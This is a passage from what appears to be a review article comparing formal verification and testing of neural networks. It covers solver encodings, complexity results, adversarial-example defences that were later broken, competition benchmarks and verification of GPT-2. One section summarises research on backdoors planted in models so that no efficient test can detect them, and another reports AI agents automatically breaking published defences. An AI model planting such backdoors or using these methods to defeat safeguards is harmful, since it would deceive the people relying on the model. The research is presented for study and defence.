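Another way to verify a network is to translate the search for a counterexample into constraints that existing solvers accept. These constraints are the network's equations, the limits on the input, and the negation of the property, in this case y > 1.5. If the solver finds values that satisfy all of these constraints, the input among them is a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, it has proved the property for every input within the limits.

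Mixed-integer solvers handle linear constraints in which some variables have to be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe how to write a ReLU in this form. Suppose the ReLU's input v lies between l and u. Let r be its output, and add a variable s and a switch t that must be 0 or 1:

v = r − s, r ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, r ≤ u(1 − t), s ≤ −lt

If t = 0, then s must be zero and r = v, so the ReLU is on. If t = 1, then r must be zero and v = −s, so it is off. The solver first lets t take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, and then branches on any switches with fractional values. With t free in this range, the constraints reduce to r ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), the same upper line that CROWN uses for a single ReLU. The encoding needs limits l and u for every ReLU, which interval propagation can provide.

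Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a formula that mixes logic and arithmetic can be satisfied. They can treat a ReLU as an "or" between two linear cases, but a simple version of this approach may have to try every combination of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that puts off splitting ReLUs into their two cases for as long as possible. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows the two to take values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

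Katz and colleagues demonstrate it on the same equations as the network without the spike. The solver looks for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5, starting with all the variables at zero. It raises y to 0.5, then raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5 to match. The ReLU's input is still zero, so the solver raises that too, and finally it sets x to 0.5. The values now satisfy all the constraints, and the solver did not need to split.

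If we instead ask for y above 1.5, no repair can succeed. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases after trying to repair it a set number of times (five in the experiments). Here both cases lead to a contradiction, which proves that y never exceeds 1.5. The method is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, though the program Katz and colleagues tested used rounded arithmetic for speed.

Delaying the splits saves a lot of work. The aircraft networks in Katz and colleagues' experiments had 300 ReLUs each, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of ReLU states. Reluplex needed about 76,000 splits in total to prove two properties of 42 such networks. Katz and colleagues often observed that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tighter limits fixed the state of all the others.

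Modern verifiers combine these approaches. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN mainly uses branch and bound with linear relaxation, but uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks.

### How hard can verification be?

Katz and colleagues also showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also provide one for every other problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

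The proof turns a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Give the network one input for each letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and write "not C" as 1 − C. For a clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network calculates

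1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

For each clause of a 3-SAT formula, the network computes 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. Its output is the sum over all n clauses. The property "the output is below n" then has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause. So a fast, complete verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This works only if every input is 0 or 1. If all the inputs are 0.5, every clause gets a value of 1, whether or not the clauses can be satisfied together. Katz and colleagues added a check to force the inputs close to 0 or 1, but the check as they wrote it also accepts 0.5. Sälzer and Lange repaired this part of the proof. They also fixed the part that shows the problem is in NP, which did not account for the fact that a counterexample might have too many digits to write down. They did this by proposing a state for every ReLU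 instead of an input. With the states fixed, linear programming can find a counterexample of manageable length in polynomial time.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the complement of this problem, deciding whether a property holds for every input, is coNP-complete even for very narrow networks. Most researchers doubt that every true property has a proof as short and easy to check as a counterexample.

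If P ≠ NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network and every property. A verifier can still be sound and fast if it sometimes returns "unknown", as CROWN does. A complete verifier could also be fast on most of the networks people care about, but it would have to be slow on some others.

Limiting the size or shape of the network often doesn't make the problem easy. Sälzer and Lange proved that it remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, with a single hidden layer and one output. Bournez and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete even for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four units in each layer, if there can be many layers. They encode all the true-or-false choices as the digits of a single number in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and the network reads the digits one at a time. With n choices, there are 2ⁿ separate places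 between 0 and 1 where a failure could lie. The problem is easy with one unit per layer, but how hard it is with two or three is still unknown.

In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) tested mathematically whether the hard cases depend on weights that match up too perfectly to occur in practice. The test added random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight, where the original weights were between −1 and 1. Even with this noise, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network. Soltanalian notes that this does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

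Some cases are easy. Sälzer and Lange showed that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. ReLUs that are stable over the whole input set don't add to the difficulty, since a verifier can replace them with linear formulas. This is one reason local robustness is easier to prove at a small perturbation radius, where fewer ReLUs can change state.

### From samples to proof

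Test results can also be part of a proof if we know a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. For the network without the spike, L = 1.

Run that network at −1, 0 and 1. The outputs are 1, 0 and 1. Every other input is within 0.5 of one of these, so its output is at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the property is proved for infinitely many inputs with three tests. (In this case the test at 0 is enough by itself. The output there is 0 and no input is more than 1 away, so y ≤ 1.)

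The same three tests give the same outputs on the network with the spike, where the property is false. The only difference is the value of L, which is 2,000,001 for the spiked network. With that value, even 10,000 evenly spaced tests show only that y is at most about 201. About 4 million evenly spaced tests would be close enough together to determine whether the property holds, and at least one of them would fall within the stretch of inputs where it fails.

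If we estimated L from the steepest slope between randomly chosen inputs, we would almost certainly miss the spike again. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about CLEVER, an earlier method that estimates a network's robustness using sampling and extreme value theory. Its estimate can be informative, but it is not a guaranteed bound.

A quick way to prove a bound on L is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the separate layers. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, warn that the result is usually far too high. Even for the two-ReLU network, the product is 2, although the true constant is 1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and adding the two outputs can stretch them by √2 again. With L = 2, the three tests no longer prove the property, but five evenly spaced tests do. Calculating the exact constant is NP-hard in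 general.

Some designers avoid the problem by building networks from layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the whole network does too. One run on an input is then enough to prove local robustness around it. Brau and colleagues give the radius, measured in ordinary straight-line distance, as

radius = (top score − next highest score)/(√2 × L)

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, no change smaller than about 0.35 can alter the network's answer. But the network must be trained to have large leads under this restriction, or the guaranteed radius will be too small to be useful.

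Covering a larger set with tests quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a network has d inputs between −1 and 1, and we measure distance by the largest change to any single input. A grid with the values −1, 0 and 1 for each input has 3ᵈ points. That is 9 tests for two inputs, 59,049 for ten, and more than 10³⁷⁴ for the 784 pixels of a small image. If each test covers the inputs within 0.5 of it, which form a box with sides of length 1, better placement reduces the number of tests needed to 2ᵈ. For 784 pixels this is still more than 10²³⁶. A test covers more if its output is well below the limit, as the one at 0 did, but outputs aren't guaranteed to be that low everywhere.

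Splitting on ReLUs runs into the same problem in the worst case. A network with one hidden layer of n units and d inputs can have roughly nᵈ linear pieces, and deeper networks can have many more. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking the pieces one by one is essentially the best method in the worst case. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. In practice, branch and bound can do much better, because a single good bound can settle an enormous number of pieces at once.

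## What can each method reveal that the other cannot?

Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a set, and the proof stays true even if the mix of those inputs changes or an attacker chooses them. Testing shows how often a network is right on real data, and it can uncover faults that nobody thought to specify a property for.

### Proof against an opponent

The spiked network from the last section fails only on a stretch of inputs about 10⁻⁶ wide, so a tester who draws inputs evenly from −1 to 1 can correctly report a tiny failure rate. But if all inputs fell between 0.5 and 0.500002, the same network would fail about half the time. An opponent who could read its weights could calculate where the spike is and make the network fail every time. For the network without the spike, a verifier can prove that the output is at most 1.5 for every input from −1 to 1, including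 any that an opponent chooses.

A proof of local robustness covers much less, because it applies only to inputs near one chosen input. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that nobody can list in advance all the natural inputs that a network will receive. A user could run a verifier on each new image as it arrives, but this would show only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

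### Defences that later failed

Research on adversarial examples has shown how misleading a failed search can be. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Many groups have published defences, which are training methods or extra components meant to make a network resist such changes. The usual evidence for a defence was that searches for adversarial examples mostly failed against it.

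Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker who knew the network's weights. Seven disrupted the gradients that an attacker follows to find failing inputs, but did not remove those inputs. Some contained steps with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some used calculations so long that the gradient became tiny or enormous. Athalye and colleagues estimated the gradients in other ways and searched again. Accuracy under attack fell below 10% for six of the seven and to 55% for the other.

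The remaining two defences used adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. One of them kept 47% accuracy under attack, consistent with its designers' claims. The study left out two defences that came with proofs, so it does not directly compare proof with testing.

In 2017 almost no designers tried attacks adapted to their own defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got past all thirteen recent defences they examined, most of which gave no protection at all. The attacks used only known techniques, but no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one. The thirteen are not a random sample, because Tramèr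 and colleagues chose them for variety, but they reported the results for every defence they had initially selected.

By 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, *AutoAdvExBench*, 2025). One recent defence had looked unusually convincing because it did well against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and because the image changes that did fool it looked meaningful to people, which is often a sign that the search for such changes is working properly. But *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) showed that the defence had disrupted the gradients and was less robust than its designers had claimed.

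Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, fooled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial models with altered images, using methods about ten years old. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found a similar weakness in defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a network's training data. Simple changes to the attacks recovered substantially more of the data than the standard tests had suggested.

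Tramèr and colleagues thought that nobody could automate adapting an attack to a defence, but AI agents have since begun to do it. Carlini and colleagues gave agents the paper and code for each of 51 real defences and asked them to break it. The best agent broke 21%, and in a later version of *AutoAdvExBench* a group of agents together broke 37%. Some of the defences may have been badly tuned, so these successes do not all refute the original designs. But the AI models used are now more than a year old, and current ones are much more capable.

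### What does an unsuccessful search show?

Suppose that, before a search, the probability that a defence has a weakness is v, and that the search would find an existing weakness with probability s. If the search finds nothing, then

probability of a weakness = v(1 − s)/(v(1 − s) + 1 − v)

Given the record above, 0.9 seems a reasonable value for v, the probability that a new defence has a weakness. If s, the probability that a search finds a weakness that exists, is 0.99, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability of a weakness from 90% to about 8%. If s is 0.5, the probability falls only to about 82%.

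For random tests, the failure rate and the number of tests determine s, the probability of detecting a failure if one exists. An adversarial search has no such formula, because s depends on how well the search suits the particular network. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences and found that the designers' own searches had missed or understated the weaknesses of all of them, so s was probably low for many of those searches.

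Testers can check for signs that a search is not working. Athalye and colleagues recommend letting the search change the image without limit. It should then always succeed, since it could replace the image with a completely different one. It is also a bad sign if random sampling finds failures that the search missed. The designers of the defence that kept 47% accuracy had made all the recommended checks, which suggests that the checks are useful. But they catch only some kinds of faulty search, so passing them doesn't show that s is close to 1.

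For language models, a failed automated search is especially weak evidence that no successful attack exists. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human experts routinely find successful attacks by creative trial and error where automated methods have failed.

### Failures that no efficient test can find

In some cases s is close to zero for every practical search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a network to approve or reject loans. A dishonest firm could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that works with a secret key. Anyone with the key could get any application approved by changing it slightly.

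Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor in a neural network can escape every efficient test, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most of cryptography relies on their existence. Under this assumption, a firm that trains a network for a bank can add a backdoor whatever training procedure it uses. Without the firm's secret key, no polynomial-time method can find even one input on which the altered network and the original give different outputs. This holds even if the bank reads the weights, although it might then notice that the firm had added something.

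They also proved that a backdoor can be hidden in the weights themselves so that no polynomial-time method can distinguish the altered network from an unaltered one, even with all the weights and the training data. This result needs the more specific assumption that certain problems about lattices or about hidden patterns in graphs are hard. It also covers only particular training methods for networks with one hidden layer.

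A verifier could do better than testing if the backdoor is hidden only from tests. Suppose a fast, sound verifier can prove that the honest network is locally robust around some loan application. The altered network is not robust there, so the verifier can't return "proved". It can't return "violated" either, because the counterexample would be an input on which the two networks differ, and no fast method can find one. It must therefore return "unknown", and a bank that required a proof would reject the altered network even though the network would pass every practical test.

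If the backdoor is hidden in the weights, the verifier is less useful. It is still sound, so it never returns "proved" for an altered network. But no fast method can distinguish altered networks from unaltered ones, so a fast verifier must return "proved" about equally often for both, which means almost never. The bank is safe from false assurance, but an honest firm can't use this verifier to reassure the bank. A complete verifier would eventually find the difference, but not in polynomial time. As the last section explained, some networks must be hard to verify if P ≠ NP, and a firm that could hide a backdoor in this way could produce hard ones on purpose.

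If a fast verifier can usually prove that the honest networks from some training method are robust, then nobody can hide a backdoor in the weights of such networks, at least not one that works within the proved radius. This is a reason to train networks to be easy to verify.

It is unclear how often hidden backdoors of this kind could occur in practice. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that in one of the 2022 constructions, anyone without the key can efficiently find changes at least as effective as the backdoor's. The paper extends the theory to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must have random weights that training leaves alone, and fewer outputs than inputs. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, like pixel values.

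A dishonest firm can plant a backdoor in a network that makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could let a forbidden image pass as a harmless one. If the first layer compresses its input strongly enough, the weights of honest and altered networks are so similar statistically that even unlimited computation could not reliably tell them apart. Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, so a complete verifier with unlimited time would report a violation for both and would not show which one the firm had altered. The firm knows how to produce these pairs, which nobody else can do in polynomial time under standard cryptographic assumptions.

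Customers can also protect themselves without detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the firm prove that it ran the agreed training procedure using random numbers that the customer can trust. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that customers can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, depending on the pattern that the correct answers follow.

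Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study whether a defender can detect a backdoor at the moment someone uses it. The backdoor responds to one randomly chosen input. The defender sees an input, predicts the right output from the network's behaviour on other inputs, and flags the input if the actual output is different. With unlimited computation, this works as long as the backdoor changes a small enough share of all outputs, and that share has to be smaller for more flexible types of network. But under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defence works for every function that a computer can evaluate efficiently.

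### What testing adds

Testing can measure a network's accuracy on many tasks for which nobody can write the mathematical condition a verifier needs, because a test of accuracy needs only people's labels. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, lists the difficulty of writing such conditions as one of the main limits of formal verification, along with the difficulty of handling large networks. Its criticisms of testing are that labelling takes a lot of work, that there is no good measure of how much a set of tests covers, and that test data may not resemble real use.

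Testing can also reveal faults that nobody had thought to rule out. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a network trained to detect Covid-19 from chest x-rays. The positive and negative examples came from different collections, and the network partly learned to tell them apart by features such as the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. It did very well on test images from the same two collections, so those tests did not reveal the fault. A verifier would not have found it either, because nobody would have thought to specify that this space must not affect the diagnosis.

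Researchers found the problem by examining which parts of the image influenced the network. They then tested the network on new images that combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, and it did worse on these. Once people know about such a fault, they can write a property that forbids it and use a verifier to check that property.

A test can also cover a whole running system, including the camera, the surrounding software and the rounding of numbers, whereas a verifier covers only the parts that somebody has described mathematically. A verifier also needs the network's weights, which the companies behind most leading AI models keep secret. Zhang and colleagues fooled commercial models with altered images without knowing the models' weights or design, so they could not have run a verifier on them.

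### Could the belief easily have been false?

Many philosophers think that knowledge requires more than a true belief with good reasons behind it. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that shows 8:14, and it happens to be 8:14. Their belief about the time is true, and reading a clock is normally a good reason for such a belief. But they would have believed the same thing a minute later, when it was false. According to the "safety" condition on knowledge (which is unrelated to whether a system is safe to use), a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. More precisely, the belief must be true in every nearby possible world in which the person still holds it. A nearby world is a way things could easily have turned out.

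Vandenburgh proposes judging machine learning by this condition and argues that people should trust a network only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. The Covid detector fails the condition even when its diagnosis is right, because it could have given the same diagnosis to a healthy patient positioned the same way.

Whether a robustness proof meets the safety condition better than a test record depends on the belief in question. The belief that no image within a certain radius changes the network's answer is mathematical, so if it is true, it is true in every possible world, and even a lucky guess would count as safe. A common repair is to ask whether the same method could easily have produced a false belief. A sound verifier does well by this standard because it never reports a false property as proved. An unsuccessful search for a counterexample does badly because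 it could have ended the same way on a network that has a weakness, as happened with many defences that were later broken. Random tests can at best support a safe belief that failures are rare.

Doctors are more interested in beliefs about the world, such as "this patient is healthy", and a robustness proof may not help with these. A network that answers "healthy" for every image is robust at any radius, and if 2% of patients have the disease, it is also right 98% of the time. But a doctor who trusted it would believe that even the patients with the disease were healthy. Safety requires the answer to change when the patient's condition does, and a robustness proof shows only that it stays the same when the image changes slightly.

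Pixel distance is also a poor guide to which worlds are nearby. Vandenburgh points out that a patient could easily have stood a few centimetres to one side, which would have changed many pixels. Conversely, a hacker could replace a healthy patient's x-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's. The copy is at zero pixel distance from the sick patient's x-ray, but in most hospitals such a swap is a remote possibility. A proof at a small radius therefore covers only some of the nearby worlds, such as those with slightly different camera noise. For those worlds it is better than a test record, because it covers all of them for this particular patient.

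A test record covers more kinds of variation than a proof, but it only shows how the network performs on average. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is nearby if it is likely enough given the network's output. An overall failure rate may not be enough to tell whether an error is nearby in this sense. If a network fails on 0.03% of patients and diagnoses a disease in one patient out of 1,000, up to 30% of those diagnoses could be wrong. The risk can also differ between hospitals. If a network mistakes SARS for Covid, its Covid diagnoses may be safe where SARS is rare, but where SARS is common, even the correct ones are unsafe because the patient could easily have had SARS instead.

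Vandenburgh also argues that a network doesn't have to withstand every possible attack to provide knowledge. Visitors to an ordinary zoo can know that they are looking at a zebra, even though somebody could have disguised a mule. Knowledge depends on whether an attack is likely, and a hospital can make attacks less likely by controlling access to its images. On this view, a proof of robustness against attackers adds little where attacks are unlikely.

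A defence's occasional failures matter much more on social media, where attackers can submit their own images. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can try many versions of an image in private and publish only one that works. If tests show that a defence stops 95% of attempts, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker will need about 20 attempts on average.

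## Which networks and properties have been verified?

Verifiers can prove or disprove most of the properties researchers give them for small and medium-sized networks. They can also handle some much larger networks if the set of inputs is small enough. The broadest evidence comes from the 2026 round of the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP.

### The 2026 competition

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, with networks ranging from aircraft controllers to image classifiers. The time limit was 20 seconds for some small text classifiers and averaged 20 minutes for the largest network. The leading verifiers each ran on a single graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, so the results reflect modest computing power.

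α,β-CROWN came first, as Ladner and colleagues report. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, of which 1,947 were proofs. Its developers had built it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The third-placed verifier, PyRAT, solved 2,679 instances and proved 1,586 of them.

Finding counterexamples was much easier than finding proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, ran a gradient search for counterexamples and then tried linear relaxation, without splitting the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many.

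The 94% figure doesn't apply to networks in general. Researchers proposed the benchmarks, and the participating teams voted on which ones would count in the main track. Proposers often simplified a network to make it easier to verify. For example, the object detector in one benchmark is YOLOv2 with most of its layers replaced by a much smaller network. Nearly a third of all instances came from one benchmark of text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. However, some proposers made their benchmarks harder by leaving out images that a quick run of CROWN could verify.

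The range of networks and properties is still wide:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Inputs that one property covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying that a controller stays safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | every state within fixed limits |
| Screening questions to a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | a box around many rewordings of one sentence |
| Predicting power flows in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | changes to one pattern of demand |
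| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | one image, with each value changed by up to 1/255 |
| Recognising objects from a moving camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | camera movements of, for example, 0.01 mm |
| Generating images of a car at a set distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | a small range of distances and random variations |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | one photograph, with anything from one pixel to all of them changed |

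Many of these properties are unrelated to small changes to images. In the power-flow benchmark, the verifier must show that the network's predictions don't violate the grid's physical limits by more than a set tolerance. Other benchmarks require that a larger input never gives a smaller output, or that a network's estimate of a record's position in a database is never off by more than a certain amount.

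Researchers can apply verifiers to text without verifying a language model, as in the chatbot benchmark. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate small network uses the list to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The proof covers only the small network, and only for lists within a certain range, called a box. If the language model turned a reworded sentence into a list outside the box, the proof would not apply to that sentence.

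### How large are the input sets?

The properties of large networks with many inputs usually cover only tiny changes to the input. In the benchmark for small vision transformers, each colour value of each pixel may change by one step on a scale of 256. Nobody would notice the difference, but the property still covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images. In the camera benchmark, the property covers a movement of 0.01 mm, about a tenth of the thickness of a sheet of paper.

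The networks in the controller benchmark have at most 4,000 parameters, but the property must hold in every state of the system within the given limits, so a proof covers everything the controller should encounter. Because the networks have only two to six inputs, it is practical for a verifier to divide the whole input range into small pieces.

The benchmark for the 138-million-parameter network had 18 instances. The competition awarded up to 100 points per benchmark, relative to the best verifier on it, and α,β-CROWN earned 2,344 of a possible 2,400. It must have solved some of these 18 instances, because a zero on any benchmark would have limited it to 2,300. But solving an instance can mean finding a counterexample instead of proving the property, and it is far easier to prove that changing one pixel is harmless than to prove the same for changes to all pixels.

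### Training networks to be verifiable

Much of the progress in verification has come from changing the networks. In certified training, developers train a network so that a verifier can prove properties of it more easily. For each training example, they calculate bounds on the network's scores for all inputs within some radius of the example. They then adjust the weights to improve the worst case the bounds allow, in which the right class gets its lowest possible score and the other classes get their highest.

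If the bounds are loose, this worst case may be one that no real input can produce, and training against it costs accuracy. A recent method called MTL-IBP therefore combines two measures of error:

loss = (1 − w) × loss on an adversarial example + w × loss at the interval bounds

A larger w makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate.

Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained in this way. The data sets include CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour images in ten classes, and TinyImageNet, which has somewhat larger images in 200 classes. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 test images per network. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out.

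The last column below gives the share of images that the network classified correctly but that had a counterexample within the radius. It follows from the other columns, assuming that every check that didn't time out ended in a proof or a counterexample.

| Data set and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
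| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

Certified accuracy can be lower than standard accuracy because the network changes its answer within the radius or because the verifier ran out of time. For the normal network at 2/255, the gap is 17.5 percentage points. At least 10.92 of these are due to the network changing its answer, and up to 6.58 may be due to the verifier. The network's true accuracy under the worst possible changes to the input is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%. At 8/255, almost the whole gap is due to the network changing its answer.

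At 2/255, the wide network may well be more robust than the normal one and simply harder to verify. Its certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, and slightly fewer of its images had counterexamples.

Each figure has a margin of error of about one percentage point when used to predict certified accuracy on new images from the same source.

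Training a network to be verifiable greatly reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. Networks trained without regard to verification can classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 57% for the networks trained for verification at a radius of 8/255.

### Transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify than the networks discussed so far. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. In an attention layer, the network calculates a score for how relevant each token is to a given one. A function called softmax then turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into positive weights that add up to 1:

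weight of token j = e^(sⱼ)/(e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K))

The layer uses these weights to average information from all the tokens. Changing one score changes every weight, and each score is a sum of products in which both factors depend on the input. The bounds for ReLUs don't cover either operation.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found an exact solution for one part of the problem. Suppose a verifier knows only a lower and an upper limit for each score, and wants the lowest possible value of a weighted average

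c₁ × (weight of token 1) + … + c_K × (weight of token K)

The minimum always occurs when every score is at its upper or lower limit. K tokens have 2ᴷ such combinations, but the verifier needs to check only K + 1 of them. It sorts the tokens by their values of c, gives those before a cutoff their highest scores and the rest their lowest, and tries every possible cutoff. For 49 tokens, this takes 50 calculations instead of about 560 trillion.

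They added this method to CROWN and tested it on small attention networks that process an image of a digit as a series of patches. For a network that distinguished only 0 from 1, with 49 patches and a radius of 0.03, the share of correctly classified images with a proof rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. With all ten digits and 16 patches, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. No method that uses only the separate limits on the scores can calculate a better bound on this average, so further progress requires tracking how the scores change together.

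The products inside the scores allow a different improvement. Take two numbers x and y between 0 and 1. Their product is at most x and also at most y, so both of these are valid linear upper bounds. The smaller of the two is a better bound, but it isn't linear. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, noticed that it can be written with a ReLU:

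min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y)

A verifier can now apply the linear bounds it already has for ReLUs, which give

xy ≤ (1 − λ)x + λy, for any λ from 0 to 1

*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds with adjustable parameters (λ), which can be tuned to get the best final result, as in α-CROWN. An earlier method had always used the equivalent of λ = 0. In 1,400 tests on ten small transformers that judge whether a text is positive or negative, the new bounds were more precise for most tasks but took longer to calculate.

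### GPT-2

The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is about as large a language model as anyone has tried to verify from input to output. It has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether GPT-2 would still predict the same next token if every number in a text's embeddings could vary by up to 0.002.

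Verification that compared GPT-2's predicted token with only the other 19 most likely ones succeeded for 45 of 50 texts (90%), taking about 18 seconds each. An adversarial search also failed to change the prediction for 90% of the texts, so there was little or nothing more to certify. When the comparison covered all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, the certified rate fell to 40%, mainly because the bound for the less likely tokens was crude. Most of the failures in the full comparison therefore reflect the method rather than GPT-2.

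The radius of 0.002 is at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest embedding produced by swapping one token for another. The original text is therefore the only actual text in the set, so the result does not show what GPT-2 would do if a user changed a single word.

These certificates also fall short of full proofs. The method approximates GPT-2 near the text by a linear function and adds a margin for the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues have a formula for a margin guaranteed to be large enough, but for the results above they used a smaller one, which they estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases, on GPT-2 and a smaller model, and found none. This makes the certificates credible, but it doesn't prove that the doubled estimate is always large enough.

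Verification time rises steeply with model size. The same method can check whether part of an attention layer keeps giving the most weight to the same token. This took about 22 seconds per text in the second layer of the small GPT-2, and about 45 minutes in the second layer of the next larger version, which has 355 million parameters. In the larger model, the method certified only 41% of cases at a radius of 0.0005. An adversarial search failed to change the top token in 91% of cases, so about half of all cases were neither certified nor shown to fail.

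Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used larger sets that include real changes of wording. For each word, they took the embeddings of its synonyms and everything in between. They proved limits on how far a layer of a language model can differ from a simpler network trained to imitate it in a form that people can interpret. The limits were much looser for later layers of GPT-2, and adversarial searches confirmed that the imitations of those layers were worse.

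But each of these proofs covers only one layer. Current verifiers can't carry a set of rewordings through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built the set for each layer from the values that sample rewordings produced there. A rewording outside the sample might produce values that the proof doesn't cover.

Better verifiers would not always lead to more proofs, because a false property can't be proved. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's next-token prediction changed 21% of the time. The new predictions aren't necessarily mistakes, but they mean that GPT-2 is often not robust to synonyms.

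In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen, who develop the verifier NeuralSAT, published *ZonoGPT*, a paper on bounds for large GPT models. The leading language models of 2026 are far larger than GPT-2, and nobody has published a proof about the input-output behaviour of any of them.

### What is in reach

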